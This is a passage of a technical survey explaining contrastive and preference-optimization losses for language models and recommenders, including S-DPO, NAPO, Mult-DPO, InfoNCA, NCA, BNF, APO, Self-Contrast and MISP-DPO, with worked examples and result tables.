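To find out which rule fits better, Erol and colleagues fitted a mixture of the softmax and Weibull rules to image networks trained with InfoNCE. The best mixtures gave the Weibull rule a weight of 0.33 to 0.50. On held-out images, they typically raised the probability of the correct match by 25% to 43% compared with the softmax alone. The softmax therefore describes some of these comparisons poorly, but the Weibull rule can't fully replace it.

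Their proposed loss, WEINCE, keeps the softmax but changes the scores that go into it:

adjusted score = (1 − λ) × s / temperature − λ × b × log(1 − s)

The method estimates λ and b for each query from the current batch. λ stays close to zero, which leaves InfoNCE unchanged, unless the hardest negatives are near 1 and their distribution looks like a Weibull. Estimating the two values slowed training by less than 1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, rose from 51.2% to 56.0% with the larger of two networks. Other gains were smaller, and one result on another dataset fell by 0.1 points. On sentence embeddings, the correlation with reference similarity ratings rose from 71.7 to 76.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect, though with wide error margins.

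This critique applies more directly to losses over cosine similarities than to S-DPO. Implicit rewards also have a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 1, but the ceiling differs between responses, and the rewards of long responses are usually far below it. WEINCE also doesn't correct for duplicate negatives, since both copies get the same adjusted score and the softmax still counts both.

### Borrowed negatives

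Sohn could share negatives across a batch because an image has the same embedding whatever the query. A language model's probability for a title depends on the user history in the prompt, so sharing every negative with every user would require a new calculation for each combination. In *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid these calculations with a method called NAPO. When one user's loss includes another user's negative, NAPO reuses the log-probability that the model already calculated for the other user. It does this only between users whom a small conventional recommender rates as similar.

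NAPO also drops the reference model, so a score is just β times the log-probability of a title, and adds a margin γ:

L = log(1 + exp(γ) × sum over i of exp(s_i − s_p))

A margin of log 2 has the same effect as duplicating every negative. The margin grows when the conventional recommender is more confident that the negatives are irrelevant. Ding and colleagues wanted to treat doubtful negatives more cautiously than certain ones, but all negatives in a batch get the same margin.

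| Hit ratio (%) | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|
| S-DPO | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| S-DPO with borrowed negatives | 74.1 | 68.6 |
| NAPO without borrowed negatives | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| NAPO with a fixed margin | 72.4 | 68.0 |
| NAPO | 74.6 | 69.6 |

Most of the gain comes from borrowing negative titles from other prompts. This is surprising because the derivation of S-DPO requires the term β log Z(x) to cancel, which happens only between responses to the same prompt. The model also never calculates how likely a user is to choose the borrowed titles.

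The number of negatives does not explain the gain either. NAPO with one random negative per user, which borrowing raised to 11, beat S-DPO with 15 of its own. Results stopped improving by about 33 negatives, although memory allowed 209. The gain may come from comparing probabilities across prompts, which borrowing does. S-DPO only requires a chosen title to become more probable relative to the alternatives for the same user. NAPO also requires it to have a higher probability than other users' negatives, which discourages the model from lowering the probabilities of all titles together.

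### Several preferred items

Users often like more than one item. Zhu and colleagues designed Mult-DPO for data with several preferred items and several negatives, with no ranking within either group. The Plackett-Luce model can give the probability that every preferred item beats every negative, but calculating it directly requires a sum over every possible order of the preferred items. Ten preferred items have 3,628,800 orders. A shortcut reduces the sum to 1,024 terms, but this number still doubles with each additional preferred item.

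Mult-DPO replaces this probability with a simpler one. It imagines drawing k items from the softmax, where k is the number of preferred items, and putting each item back after drawing it. The approximate probability is the chance of drawing every preferred item exactly once. Apart from a constant, the loss is

L = − sum over preferred items of log(exp(s_p) / sum over all items of exp(s))

With one preferred item, this is S-DPO. With more, the approximate probability is never higher than the exact one, because some draws repeat an item. For example, if two preferred items have exp(s) of 3 and 2 and a negative has 1, the exact probability is 3/6 × 2/3 + 2/6 × 3/4 = 0.58, while the approximation is 2 × 3/6 × 2/6 = 0.33. Zhu and colleagues prove that the possible gap shrinks as the negatives gain weight relative to the preferred items, which favors hard negatives.

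The approximation also makes the preferred items compete with each other. If exp(s) is 4 and 1 for two preferred items and 1 for a negative, the softmax shares are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The loss lowers the score of the first preferred item, because its share is above 1/2, and raises the score of the second. Under the exact probability, raising the score of a preferred item always helps. Mult-DPO therefore pushes the preferred items towards equal scores, although it is meant to impose no order on them.

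Zhu and colleagues compared Mult-DPO with other methods on books, films and film discussions from Reddit. One baseline, a version of LiPO, sums a DPO-style loss over every pair of a preferred item and a negative. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they ranked the entire catalog in the test. The table gives NDCG@5 multiplied by 100. NDCG@5 rewards relevant items in the top five, with more credit for higher places. The model is Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and standard errors are about 0.2 to 0.35.

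| Training method | Goodreads | MovieLens-10M | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigRec (fine-tuning only) | 11.1 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| DPO | 8.7 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| S-DPO | 11.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| LiPO, all pairs | 12.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Mult-DPO | 12.9 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

S-DPO again beat DPO on all three datasets, but it did worse than fine-tuning alone on two of them. Its success in the earlier tests may be partly due to their design, since S-DPO trains against random items and those tests also used random items as the alternatives, whereas a full catalog also contains items that closely resemble the right one.

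Mult-DPO and LiPO both use all the preferred items and all the negatives, so comparing them tests the joint form against the pairwise form fairly directly. The joint form led on all three datasets, clearly on Reddit and by little more than the standard error on Goodreads. On MovieLens-10M, however, Mult-DPO only matched fine-tuning.

An extension of S-DPO uses ratings to sort items into more than two groups and compares each group with all lower-rated groups. It raised NDCG@5 from 6.5 to 7.3 with four groups of films and a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

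## Learning from scored responses in InfoNCA and NCA

S-DPO requires only a label for the best response, but some datasets also rate each response. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various language models, and GPT-4 rated every response from 0 to 10. Training DPO on one pair per prompt discards two of the responses and all the ratings. Chen, He and colleagues designed two losses that use all the responses and their ratings. InfoNCA is the joint form with graded labels. NCA evaluates each response separately, which stops the preferred response from losing probability as it often does under DPO.

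### Spotting the ideal model's response

InfoNCA starts from the ideal model in DPO's derivation:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z

The reward temperature α replaces the β of DPO's formula, and β now only scales the implicit rewards. InfoNCA turns this formula into a guessing game. One of K responses to a prompt came from the ideal model and the other K − 1 came from the reference model, and the task is to say which is which. If the ideal model wrote response i, the probability of getting this set of responses is

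p*(y_i) × product over j ≠ i of p_ref(y_j) = (p*(y_i) / p_ref(y_i)) × product over all j of p_ref(y_j)

The last product is the same whichever response came from the ideal model, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the K possibilities. The ratio in front of it equals exp(r_i/α)/Z, and Z cancels too. The probability that response i came from the ideal model is therefore

q_i = exp(r_i/α) / sum over j of exp(r_j/α)

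These probabilities are called soft labels, because they divide the credit among the responses instead of naming one right answer. The language model makes its own guess with the same formula, using its implicit rewards s_i, and the InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

L = − sum over i of q_i log(exp(s_i) / sum over j of exp(s_j))

Suppose the four egg responses have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and α = 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 31.2. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the model gives each response a probability of 0.25. The push on each score is the label minus the model's guess:

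| Response | Reward | Soft label | Push from InfoNCA | Push from S-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 3 | 0.64 | +0.39 | +0.75 |
| Three minutes | 2 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Boil it, boil it | 1 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Microwave it | 0 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

S-DPO pushes the three-minute response down as hard as the microwave one, while InfoNCA barely changes its score. Soft labels also keep training from widening the score gaps indefinitely. The InfoNCA loss starts at log 4 = 1.39 and reaches its minimum of 0.95 when the scores are 1 apart, like the rewards, whereas the S-DPO loss can always fall further if the gaps widen.

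### From soft labels to hard ones

Lowering α to 0.5 changes the labels to 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002. As α approaches zero, the labels approach 1, 0, 0 and 0. This leaves only one term in the sum, and the loss becomes the S-DPO loss, or the DPO loss if there are just two responses.

Chen and colleagues used a default α of 0.01 in their experiments. At that temperature, a gap of one rating point makes one label e¹⁰⁰ times as large as another, so the top-rated response gets almost the whole label unless another response ties with it. Even if they first rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, the factor would be about 22,000. Their main results are therefore evidence about a method very close to S-DPO. They also found that performance depended less on α than on β, which suggests that the exact size of the rating gaps did not matter much.

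### What a score measures

The guessing game works for any two sources of text. If one response comes from a distribution P and the rest from a distribution N, the ideal score is

s(y) = log(P(y) / N(y)) + a constant for the prompt

As with InfoNCE, a score measures how much more common a response is in the preferred source than in the source of the negatives. In InfoNCA's derivation the negatives come from the reference model, and a perfectly trained model is the ideal model. (This requires β = 1. With other values the ideal solution is proportional to p_ref × exp(r/(αβ)), and since both constants were 0.01 by default, it is so extreme that no real training would get near it.)

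UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because its responses come from many models. This does limited harm to InfoNCA, which calculates its labels from the rewards. The loss for any set of responses is therefore lowest when their scores differ by the reward gaps divided by α, regardless of who wrote them. Training still provides no direct information about kinds of text missing from the dataset.

Which model wrote each response matters more when the labels are hard and there are no rewards. Suppose a strong model wrote the preferred responses, and a weak model that begins every answer with "Sure!" wrote the negatives. A response can then get a high score by leaving out "Sure!", regardless of the cooking time it recommends.

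Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found an effect of this kind in search. They trained retrievers, which rank passages by the similarity of their embeddings to a query's, on a collection in which people had marked the relevant passages. The marked passages were more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages are also more predictable than human ones. After training, they tested whether human or machine-written versions of the same content ranked higher, on a scale from 1 (only human text in the top five) to −1 (only machine text):

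| Negatives in training | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Passages marked as relevant to other queries | −0.023 |
| The same, plus one similar but unmarked passage per query | −0.097 |
| Only the similar, unmarked passage | −0.109 |

When the negatives are marked passages, they are about as predictable as the positives, so predictability largely cancels out of the ratio. Adding the other negatives makes the ratio depend on predictability again, and the retriever learns to favor machine-written text. Similar passages are also harder negatives, and retrievers trained with them found relevant passages more accurately, so predictability may not explain the whole difference.

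### How a preferred response loses probability

Like DPO, InfoNCA constrains only the gaps between scores. In the egg example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the minimum loss of 0.95, and so do scores of −1, −2, −3 and −4. In the second case, even the ten-minute response is about 22,000 times less likely than it was before training, because an implicit reward of −1 with β = 0.1 means that its log-probability has fallen by 10.

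Real training runs show falls of this kind. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports average log-probabilities for 100 preference pairs during DPO training of GPT-2 Medium:

| Passes through the data | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61, making a typical one about 10²⁶ times less likely. But the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 117, which with β = 0.1 would reduce the loss on an average pair from about 0.69 to 0.00001. A thousand passes is far more than usual, and Chen and colleagues made only one. However, the log-probability of the preferred responses had already fallen by 33 after a hundred passes.

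Researchers call this likelihood displacement. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), recent work links it to pairs whose two responses the model treats as similar, as it probably would the ten-minute and three-minute responses. The lost probability goes to other texts, and the loss function doesn't control which ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes squeezing, a pattern in which this probability collects on outputs that already had high probability. If training makes both "ten minutes" and "three minutes" less likely, the model might start recommending six minutes, which no training pair mentions.

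### Judging each response alone

NCA fixes the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, a method that Gutmann and Hyvärinen described in 2012, which trains a classifier to tell data from noise one item at a time. (The repetition experiments by Jiang and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline.)

The game now involves a single response. A coin toss decides whether the ideal model or the reference model writes it. The probability that it came from the ideal model is

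p*(y) / (p*(y) + p_ref(y)) = σ(log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)))

and the language model's own estimate is σ(s). Nobody can sample from the ideal model, but responses from the reference model can stand in for its output if each one counts in proportion to exp(r/α)/Z. Estimating Z from the K available responses gives the NCA loss:

L = − sum over i of [q_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i)]

The first term raises each score and the second lowers it. The two terms balance when exp(s_i) = K × q_i, so a response should gain probability if its label is above the average of 1/K and lose probability if its label is lower. The best response's label is never below average, so its ideal score is never negative.

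The table returns to the case in which all four egg responses have lost probability but are correctly spaced:

| Response | Current score | Push from InfoNCA | Push from NCA | Ideal score in NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | −1 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.95 |
| Three minutes | −2 | 0 | +0.18 | −0.05 |
| Boil it, boil it | −3 | 0 | +0.07 | −1.05 |
| Microwave it | −4 | 0 | +0.03 | −2.05 |

InfoNCA has nothing left to correct. NCA raises all four scores, the best one most.

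With one pair and hard labels, the preferred response's ideal score is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If β = 0.1, NCA stops raising that response's probability once it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times what it is in the reference model. DPO doesn't limit how far a response's probability can rise or fall. Chen and colleagues found that preferred responses became less likely during training with DPO and more likely with NCA, on both paired and rated data.

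However, the formula averages over the responses in the dataset, which may not resemble what the reference model would write. If all four responses are worse than the reference model's usual answers, NCA still raises the probability of the best one.

### Four responses instead of two

Chen and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B, an open model, on UltraFeedback. They compared their losses with DPO trained on one pair of responses per prompt, on three pairs (the best response against each of the others) and on all six possible pairs. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of a fixed model. The last column shows the results when people compared answers to the MT-Bench questions with those of ordinary DPO.

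| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Wins against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA scored highest on both automatic measures, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but NCA did best with human judges. NCA scored slightly below ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval. DPO on three pairs had the lowest MT-Bench score of any trained model but did better than InfoNCA with the human judges. The win rates from the human judges match whole numbers of wins out of 160, so NCA's lead over InfoNCA amounts to four judgments.

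Because the labels were practically hard, InfoNCA and DPO on three pairs learned from the same preferred response and the same three negatives. The main difference was that InfoNCA used the joint form of the loss and DPO used the pairwise form. InfoNCA scored 0.41 points higher on MT-Bench and 0.75 higher on AlpacaEval, but 1.2 lower in human evaluation. Chen and colleagues conclude that summing DPO losses over pairs is a poor substitute for their methods, though the results support this more clearly for DPO on all six pairs than on three.

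They also varied the number of responses while always keeping the best one, the control that was missing from PRO's experiments with longer rankings:

| Responses per prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval (%) | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval (%) | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

The results in all four rows are higher with four responses than with two, so the extra negatives helped somewhat, but the gains are small for tests of this size. Part of the gains may come from harder negatives, because a set of all four responses always includes the second-best one, which a random pair usually leaves out.

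Removing the reference model hurt performance much more. When the score was just β times the log-probability, MT-Bench fell from 7.63 to 4.65 for InfoNCA and from 7.52 to 5.82 for NCA. Adding a maximum-likelihood term brought the results back up to 7.15 and 6.88. Yet SimPO, a variant of DPO, works well without a reference model, using the average log-probability per token and requiring a fixed margin between the two responses. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained a small model with DPO and found that the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses stayed within a narrow range. They suggest that the reference model's main role in DPO may be to supply a margin. Chen and colleagues' versions without a reference model had neither a margin nor a correction for length, which may be why they did poorly.

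### Mathematics and coding

The mathematics and coding experiments used only pairs, so they compare NCA with DPO and involve no extra negatives. The figures are average scores on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics:

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO made the larger model worse on six of the eight tests. Chen and colleagues think this is because the preferred response to a mathematics problem is usually the correct solution, so making it less likely does more harm than in conversation, where "preferred" only means better than the alternative.

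Nearly all of NCA's lead on the smaller model comes from three sets of word problems. On HumanEval, a coding test, NCA scored 26.8, compared with 31.7 for DPO and 28.1 before training. Chen and colleagues had already trained the larger model on the correct solutions with maximum likelihood, and NCA added only 1.6 points to its score. The smaller model had no such training, so much of its 11-point gain may come from learning the solutions, which a maximum-likelihood term could also have taught it. Chen and colleagues did not test DPO with that term added.

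A model that stays close to the preferred responses also copies their mistakes. In one example, the task is to count how often the word "a" occurs in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The correct answer is two, but the preferred response in the dataset gave three, and GPT-4 rated it 9 out of 10. After training with NCA, the model also answered three. The DPO model answered eleven because it counted letters inside other words.

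### Slowing the fall of the negatives

Mao and colleagues locate the problem in the way that falling probabilities accelerate. They report that adding a maximum-likelihood term, or deleting pairs that are nearly identical, prevents collapse on mathematical data but often gives poor results in conversation. Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss changes the push itself. For a token with probability p in the trained model and p_ref in the reference model, the push on its logit has size

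1 − p, if p is at least p_ref

p × (1 − p_ref) / p_ref, if p is below p_ref

The push raises token probabilities in preferred responses and lowers them in dispreferred ones. When a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the BNF push has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01 instead of growing to 0.99. The loss doesn't compare responses, so it works without pairs and has no β to tune. A drawback of the formula is that the push also shrinks for a preferred token whose probability has fallen below its starting value, so the loss does little to raise it again.

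Mao and colleagues trained three open models on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Each cell gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, after correction for length, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 / 78.5 | 19.2 / 42.7 | 54.9 / 87.9 |
| DPO | 60.4 / 70.5 | 29.8 / 42.2 | 77.3 / 88.5 |
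| SimPO | 52.2 / 56.6 | 36.0 / 33.7 | 72.6 / 87.7 |
| BNF | 54.8 / 77.0 | 35.2 / 39.7 | 77.5 / 88.0 |

BNF kept more mathematical ability than SimPO on every model. Compared with DPO, it did much better on mathematics but somewhat worse in conversation with Llama, and slightly worse on mathematics with the other two models. The training prompts were general, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about near-identical mathematical pairs.

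When Mao and colleagues trained Llama on only one response from each pair, its Arena-Hard score fell from 54.8 to 49.3, but its GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.0 to 80.1. Llama therefore kept much of the benefit in conversation with half as many responses and no pairs.

Work from 2026 offers several more remedies. *ACPO* concerns models that handle both images and text. With ordinary DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined markedly after 1,000 steps. ACPO puts most of the pressure on the dispreferred response, and the preferred response's reward stayed high. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes how DPO's derivation measures distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* tries small perturbations of the model and favors those that make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

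### When a preferred response should become less likely

Making preferred responses less likely isn't always harmful. In the UltraFeedback experiment, DPO did this and still raised the MT-Bench score from 6.45 to 7.34. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that it can even be desirable, because a "preferred" response was only rated above the one it was compared with. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and the preferred responses are worth 8, making them more likely could make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses came from weaker models.

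They therefore designed two losses, where s_p and s_n are the implicit rewards of the preferred response and the negative:

APO-zero: L = −σ(s_p) + σ(s_n)

APO-down: L = σ(s_p) − σ(s_p − s_n)

APO-zero raises the preferred response's score and lowers the negative's. Both effects are strongest at the start and fade as the scores move away from zero. APO-down lowers both scores, but it lowers the negative's more. At first, its two terms cancel for the preferred response, so only the negative's score falls. As the gap between the scores grows, the second term weakens and the preferred response's score begins to fall too.

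D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on four sets of pairs, all built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints during training. The model started at 41.45%.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
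| The model itself, with GPT-4 as judge | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| The model's response and GPT-4's revision of it | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| The model's response and a separate one by GPT-4 | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

Lowering the probability of the preferred responses worked best when weaker models had written most of them, and raising it worked best when GPT-4 had improved on the model's own answers. The same losses performed best on these two datasets in a second version of the benchmark, so the argument has reasonable support. It also exposes a weakness in NCA, which always favors raising the probability of the best response in the set.

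The last two rows make it harder to judge training by the probabilities of the responses. GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses in both rows, and the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses followed very similar paths in the two cases, yet APO-zero improved the model in one and harmed it in the other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to how the responses in each pair differ. A revision mainly changes what was wrong with the original, whereas two separately written responses also differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and the loss rewards the model for learning those differences too.

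## Choosing the negatives in Self-Contrast and multimodal DPO

S-DPO, InfoNCA and NCA use data that show which responses are worse. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) instead start with one good answer per prompt and use the model's own responses as negatives, without asking anyone to compare them.

Self-Contrast first trains the model on good reference answers with maximum likelihood. The model then writes 32 or 64 responses to each prompt, and a filter removes some of them. DPO then trains the model on pairs, each with the reference answer as the preferred response and one of the remaining responses as the negative. Eight negatives make eight pairs, so the loss is pairwise.

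Self-Contrast needs no new comparisons, but the reference answers in two of its three datasets came from earlier comparisons. In Nectar, the reference answer is the best of seven ranked responses, and in HH-RLHF it is the response that people preferred.

### Filtering out good answers

Suppose the reference answer to the egg question is the ten-minute response, and the model also writes "Simmer it for ten minutes, then put it in ice water." This response is just as good, but DPO would make it less likely if it were used as a negative. It would be a false negative, meaning training treats it as worse than the preferred response when it isn't. Collecting more negatives doesn't solve the problem if the same share of them is false.

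The filter is based on the assumption that responses resembling the reference answer are more likely to be good. An embedding model turns the reference answer and each response into vectors, and the filter discards the responses with the highest cosine similarity to the reference answer. Liu and colleagues kept the least similar 25% (eight of 32 responses) on Nectar and UltraChat, and the least similar 75% on HH-RLHF.

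Similarity to the reference answer does not reliably indicate correctness. The three-minute response differs from the reference by one word, so the filter would probably discard it, although it is a real and informative negative. "Steam it for twelve minutes and peel it under the tap" is good advice in different words, so the filter might keep it as a false negative.

Liu and colleagues tested how strict the filter should be by training models with one negative per prompt, drawn from pools ranging from all the responses to the one-sixteenth least similar to the reference answer. They used a reward model to check whether each negative was worse than the reference answer. Stricter filters left fewer false negatives, but the strictest ones lowered the MT-Bench score. They think this is because very dissimilar responses are often off topic or too easy to tell from a good answer. Choosing negatives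 with the reward model worked better than filtering by similarity, probably because the reward model can be used to keep a worse response that closely resembles the reference answer.

False negatives can do more damage in the joint form. Suppose one false negative has the same score as the preferred response, and seven real negatives score 2 lower. The false negative gets 51% of the total push on the negatives in the joint form and 37% in the pairwise form. Sohn could safely concentrate on the closest negatives because class labels guaranteed that those negatives belonged to a different class.

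### How many pairs the extra negatives can replace

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem about the value of extra negatives. The gradient from one DPO pair is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all possible pairs. It has two parts, one that raises the preferred response and one that lowers the negative. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of these parts and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the gradient from one pair is then

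V = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Averaging over l separate pairs reduces the variance to V/l. Using one preferred response with m negatives averages only the negatives' part, so the variance becomes

V − σ₂² + σ₂²/m

Now write λ for σ₂²/V. The m negatives are at least as good as l pairs if

1 − λ + λ/m ≤ 1/l

and solving for m gives the paper's bound:

m ≥ λ / (λ + 1/l − 1), provided that l < 1/(1 − λ)

The theorem is stated in terms of the expected error, which is zero on both sides, but the proof compares variances. The bound follows from the variances, although the inequality just before it in the appendix is backwards.

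If λ = 0.8, the results are:

| Separate pairs to match | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives needed for one preferred response | 3 | 6 | 16 | No number is enough |

The limit exists because extra negatives cannot average out the noise from the single preferred response, which here is a fifth of the total variance. If the two noise sources are uncorrelated, λ = 0.8 means that the noise from the negatives has twice the standard deviation of the noise from the preferred response.

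The theorem assumes that σ₁ is much smaller than σ₂. Liu and colleagues justify this by observing that good answers to a question tend to be alike, while bad ones can be bad in many ways. But the l pairs come from different prompts. A good answer about eggs has little in common with a good answer about tax returns, so σ₁ could be much larger than this argument suggests.

The formula also treats the negatives as independent of each other even when each is correlated with the same preferred response. This can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. With σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, for example, λ is slightly above 1 and the variance is negative with more than 100 negatives. The theorem is most reliable when ρ is zero, and when every implicit reward is still near zero, since DPO later gives each pair a different weight.

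Finally, the theorem is only about noise. It assumes that the model's own responses have the same average effect as the negatives in ordinary preference data, but false negatives would change that effect.

### Results with 1, 8 and 16 negatives

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 16,000 to 18,000 prompts from each dataset. For HH-RLHF, the table gives the percentage of the model's responses that a reward model scored above the reference answer. The row for one unfiltered negative corresponds to the first round of SPIN, an earlier method.

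| Training | UltraChat, MT-Bench | Nectar, MT-Bench | HH-RLHF, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.02 |
| DPO on existing preference pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.74 |
| One unfiltered negative | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.53 |
| One filtered negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.26 |
| Eight filtered negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.72 |
| Sixteen filtered negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.45 |

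Filtering the single negative improved every score more than adding fifteen negatives did. On Nectar, for example, the filter added 0.22 points and the fifteen negatives added 0.13. Adding negatives still helped without the filter.

The results allow a rough test of the theorem. Whatever the value of λ, going from one negative to eight should remove 14 times as much noise as going from eight to sixteen. If scores improve in proportion to the fall in noise, about 7% of the total gain should come from the second step. The MT-Bench scores fit this reasonably well, changing in the second step by −0.01 on UltraChat and 0.02 on Nectar, which is too little to mean much. But on HH-RLHF, scores rose by 1.73 points in the second step and 1.46 in the first. AlpacaEval scores on UltraChat also rose more in the second step, by 0.92 points compared with 0.35.

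Scores do not necessarily follow noise so closely. Also, the sixteen negatives on UltraChat and Nectar came from 64 responses instead of 32. Liu and colleagues kept the number of prompts per batch constant, so the models with more negatives did not get more updates. But they never estimated λ, so the theorem gives no specific limit to test. They report that Self-Contrast was competitive with DPO trained on about three times as many preference pairs, and that gains slowed as negatives were added. Both findings are compatible with the theorem, but also with almost any explanation that involves diminishing returns.

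Average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning did not rise steadily with the number of negatives either. On Nectar, it was 63.4% with one negative, 64.0% with eight and 63.3% with sixteen.

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that negatives also cannot fully replace good answers in reasoning training. When each problem had three example solutions, it helped to include some failed ones, but using only failed ones made the results worse.

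### Images as negatives

A negative can be something other than a response. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't there, an error called hallucination, because they rely too much on the text and too little on the image.

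The method, MISP-DPO, keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. Suppose a photo shows half a boiled egg on a blue plate, and the preferred answer describes it correctly. The negatives might be photos of a fried egg, a boiled egg in a bowl and an empty blue plate. The score of an image m is

s(m) = β log(p(answer | m, prompt) / p_ref(answer | m, prompt))

and the loss is the joint form that S-DPO uses, with the correct image as the preferred candidate and three other images as the negatives. Training therefore makes the description more likely with the correct photo than with the others, relative to the reference model. MISP-DPO adds an ordinary DPO loss with the correct image and two different answers, so it has text negatives too, but only one per example.

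As with NAPO's borrowed titles, the β log Z terms in DPO's derivation don't cancel in the image loss, because each image is part of the input and has its own Z. The loss can still train a model to use the image, but the Plackett-Luce model doesn't justify its exact form.

### Selecting different kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues select the three negative images from COCO, a collection of everyday photos, in the following steps:

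1. CLIP turns each image and the prompt into embeddings, which the method multiplies together to get one vector per image.
2. The method subtracts each candidate's vector from the correct image's vector.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses each difference into 128 numbers, most of them near zero, and then tries to reconstruct it. Ideally, each number represents one kind of difference, such as a change of object, color or layout.
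4. A candidate scores higher if its difference is large or hard to reconstruct.
5. The method picks the highest-scoring candidate, then adds others one at a time, with a bonus for being unlike those already chosen.

To compute the bonus, the method finds the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's 128 numbers and those of any image already chosen, subtracts it from 1, and multiplies the result by a constant. Suppose the constant is 1 and the method has already chosen the fried egg. Another fried egg scores 1.5 and has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while the empty plate scores 1.2 and has a similarity of 0.1. With the bonus, their totals are 1.6 and 2.1, so the method picks the empty plate.

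### What the importance weights correct

In the joint form, the gradient includes an average over all the negatives, weighted by their softmax shares. Calculating it for all 118,000 COCO images would take far too much computation. Importance sampling estimates such an average from a few images. It divides each image's weight by its chance of being selected, which corrects for the selection favoring some images.

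For example, suppose an image has a softmax share of 10% but is drawn half the time. Each draw is weighted by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the image's average contribution is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, equal to its share. If this correction worked perfectly, the selected images would give the same average gradient as the whole collection. Choosing them carefully could reduce noise but would not change what the model learns on average.

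Li and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a proof that their estimate is correct on average. The proof requires that images be drawn randomly and that every image with a positive softmax share have some chance of selection. But their algorithm always selects the same three images for a given set of candidates and scores, so the others have no chance. They also do not give a formula for the selection probabilities. The proof therefore does not establish that the weights correct the bias in the published procedure. A reviewer asked for an experiment that isolates the effect of importance sampling, but Li and colleagues did not provide one.

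### Selected images compared with random ones

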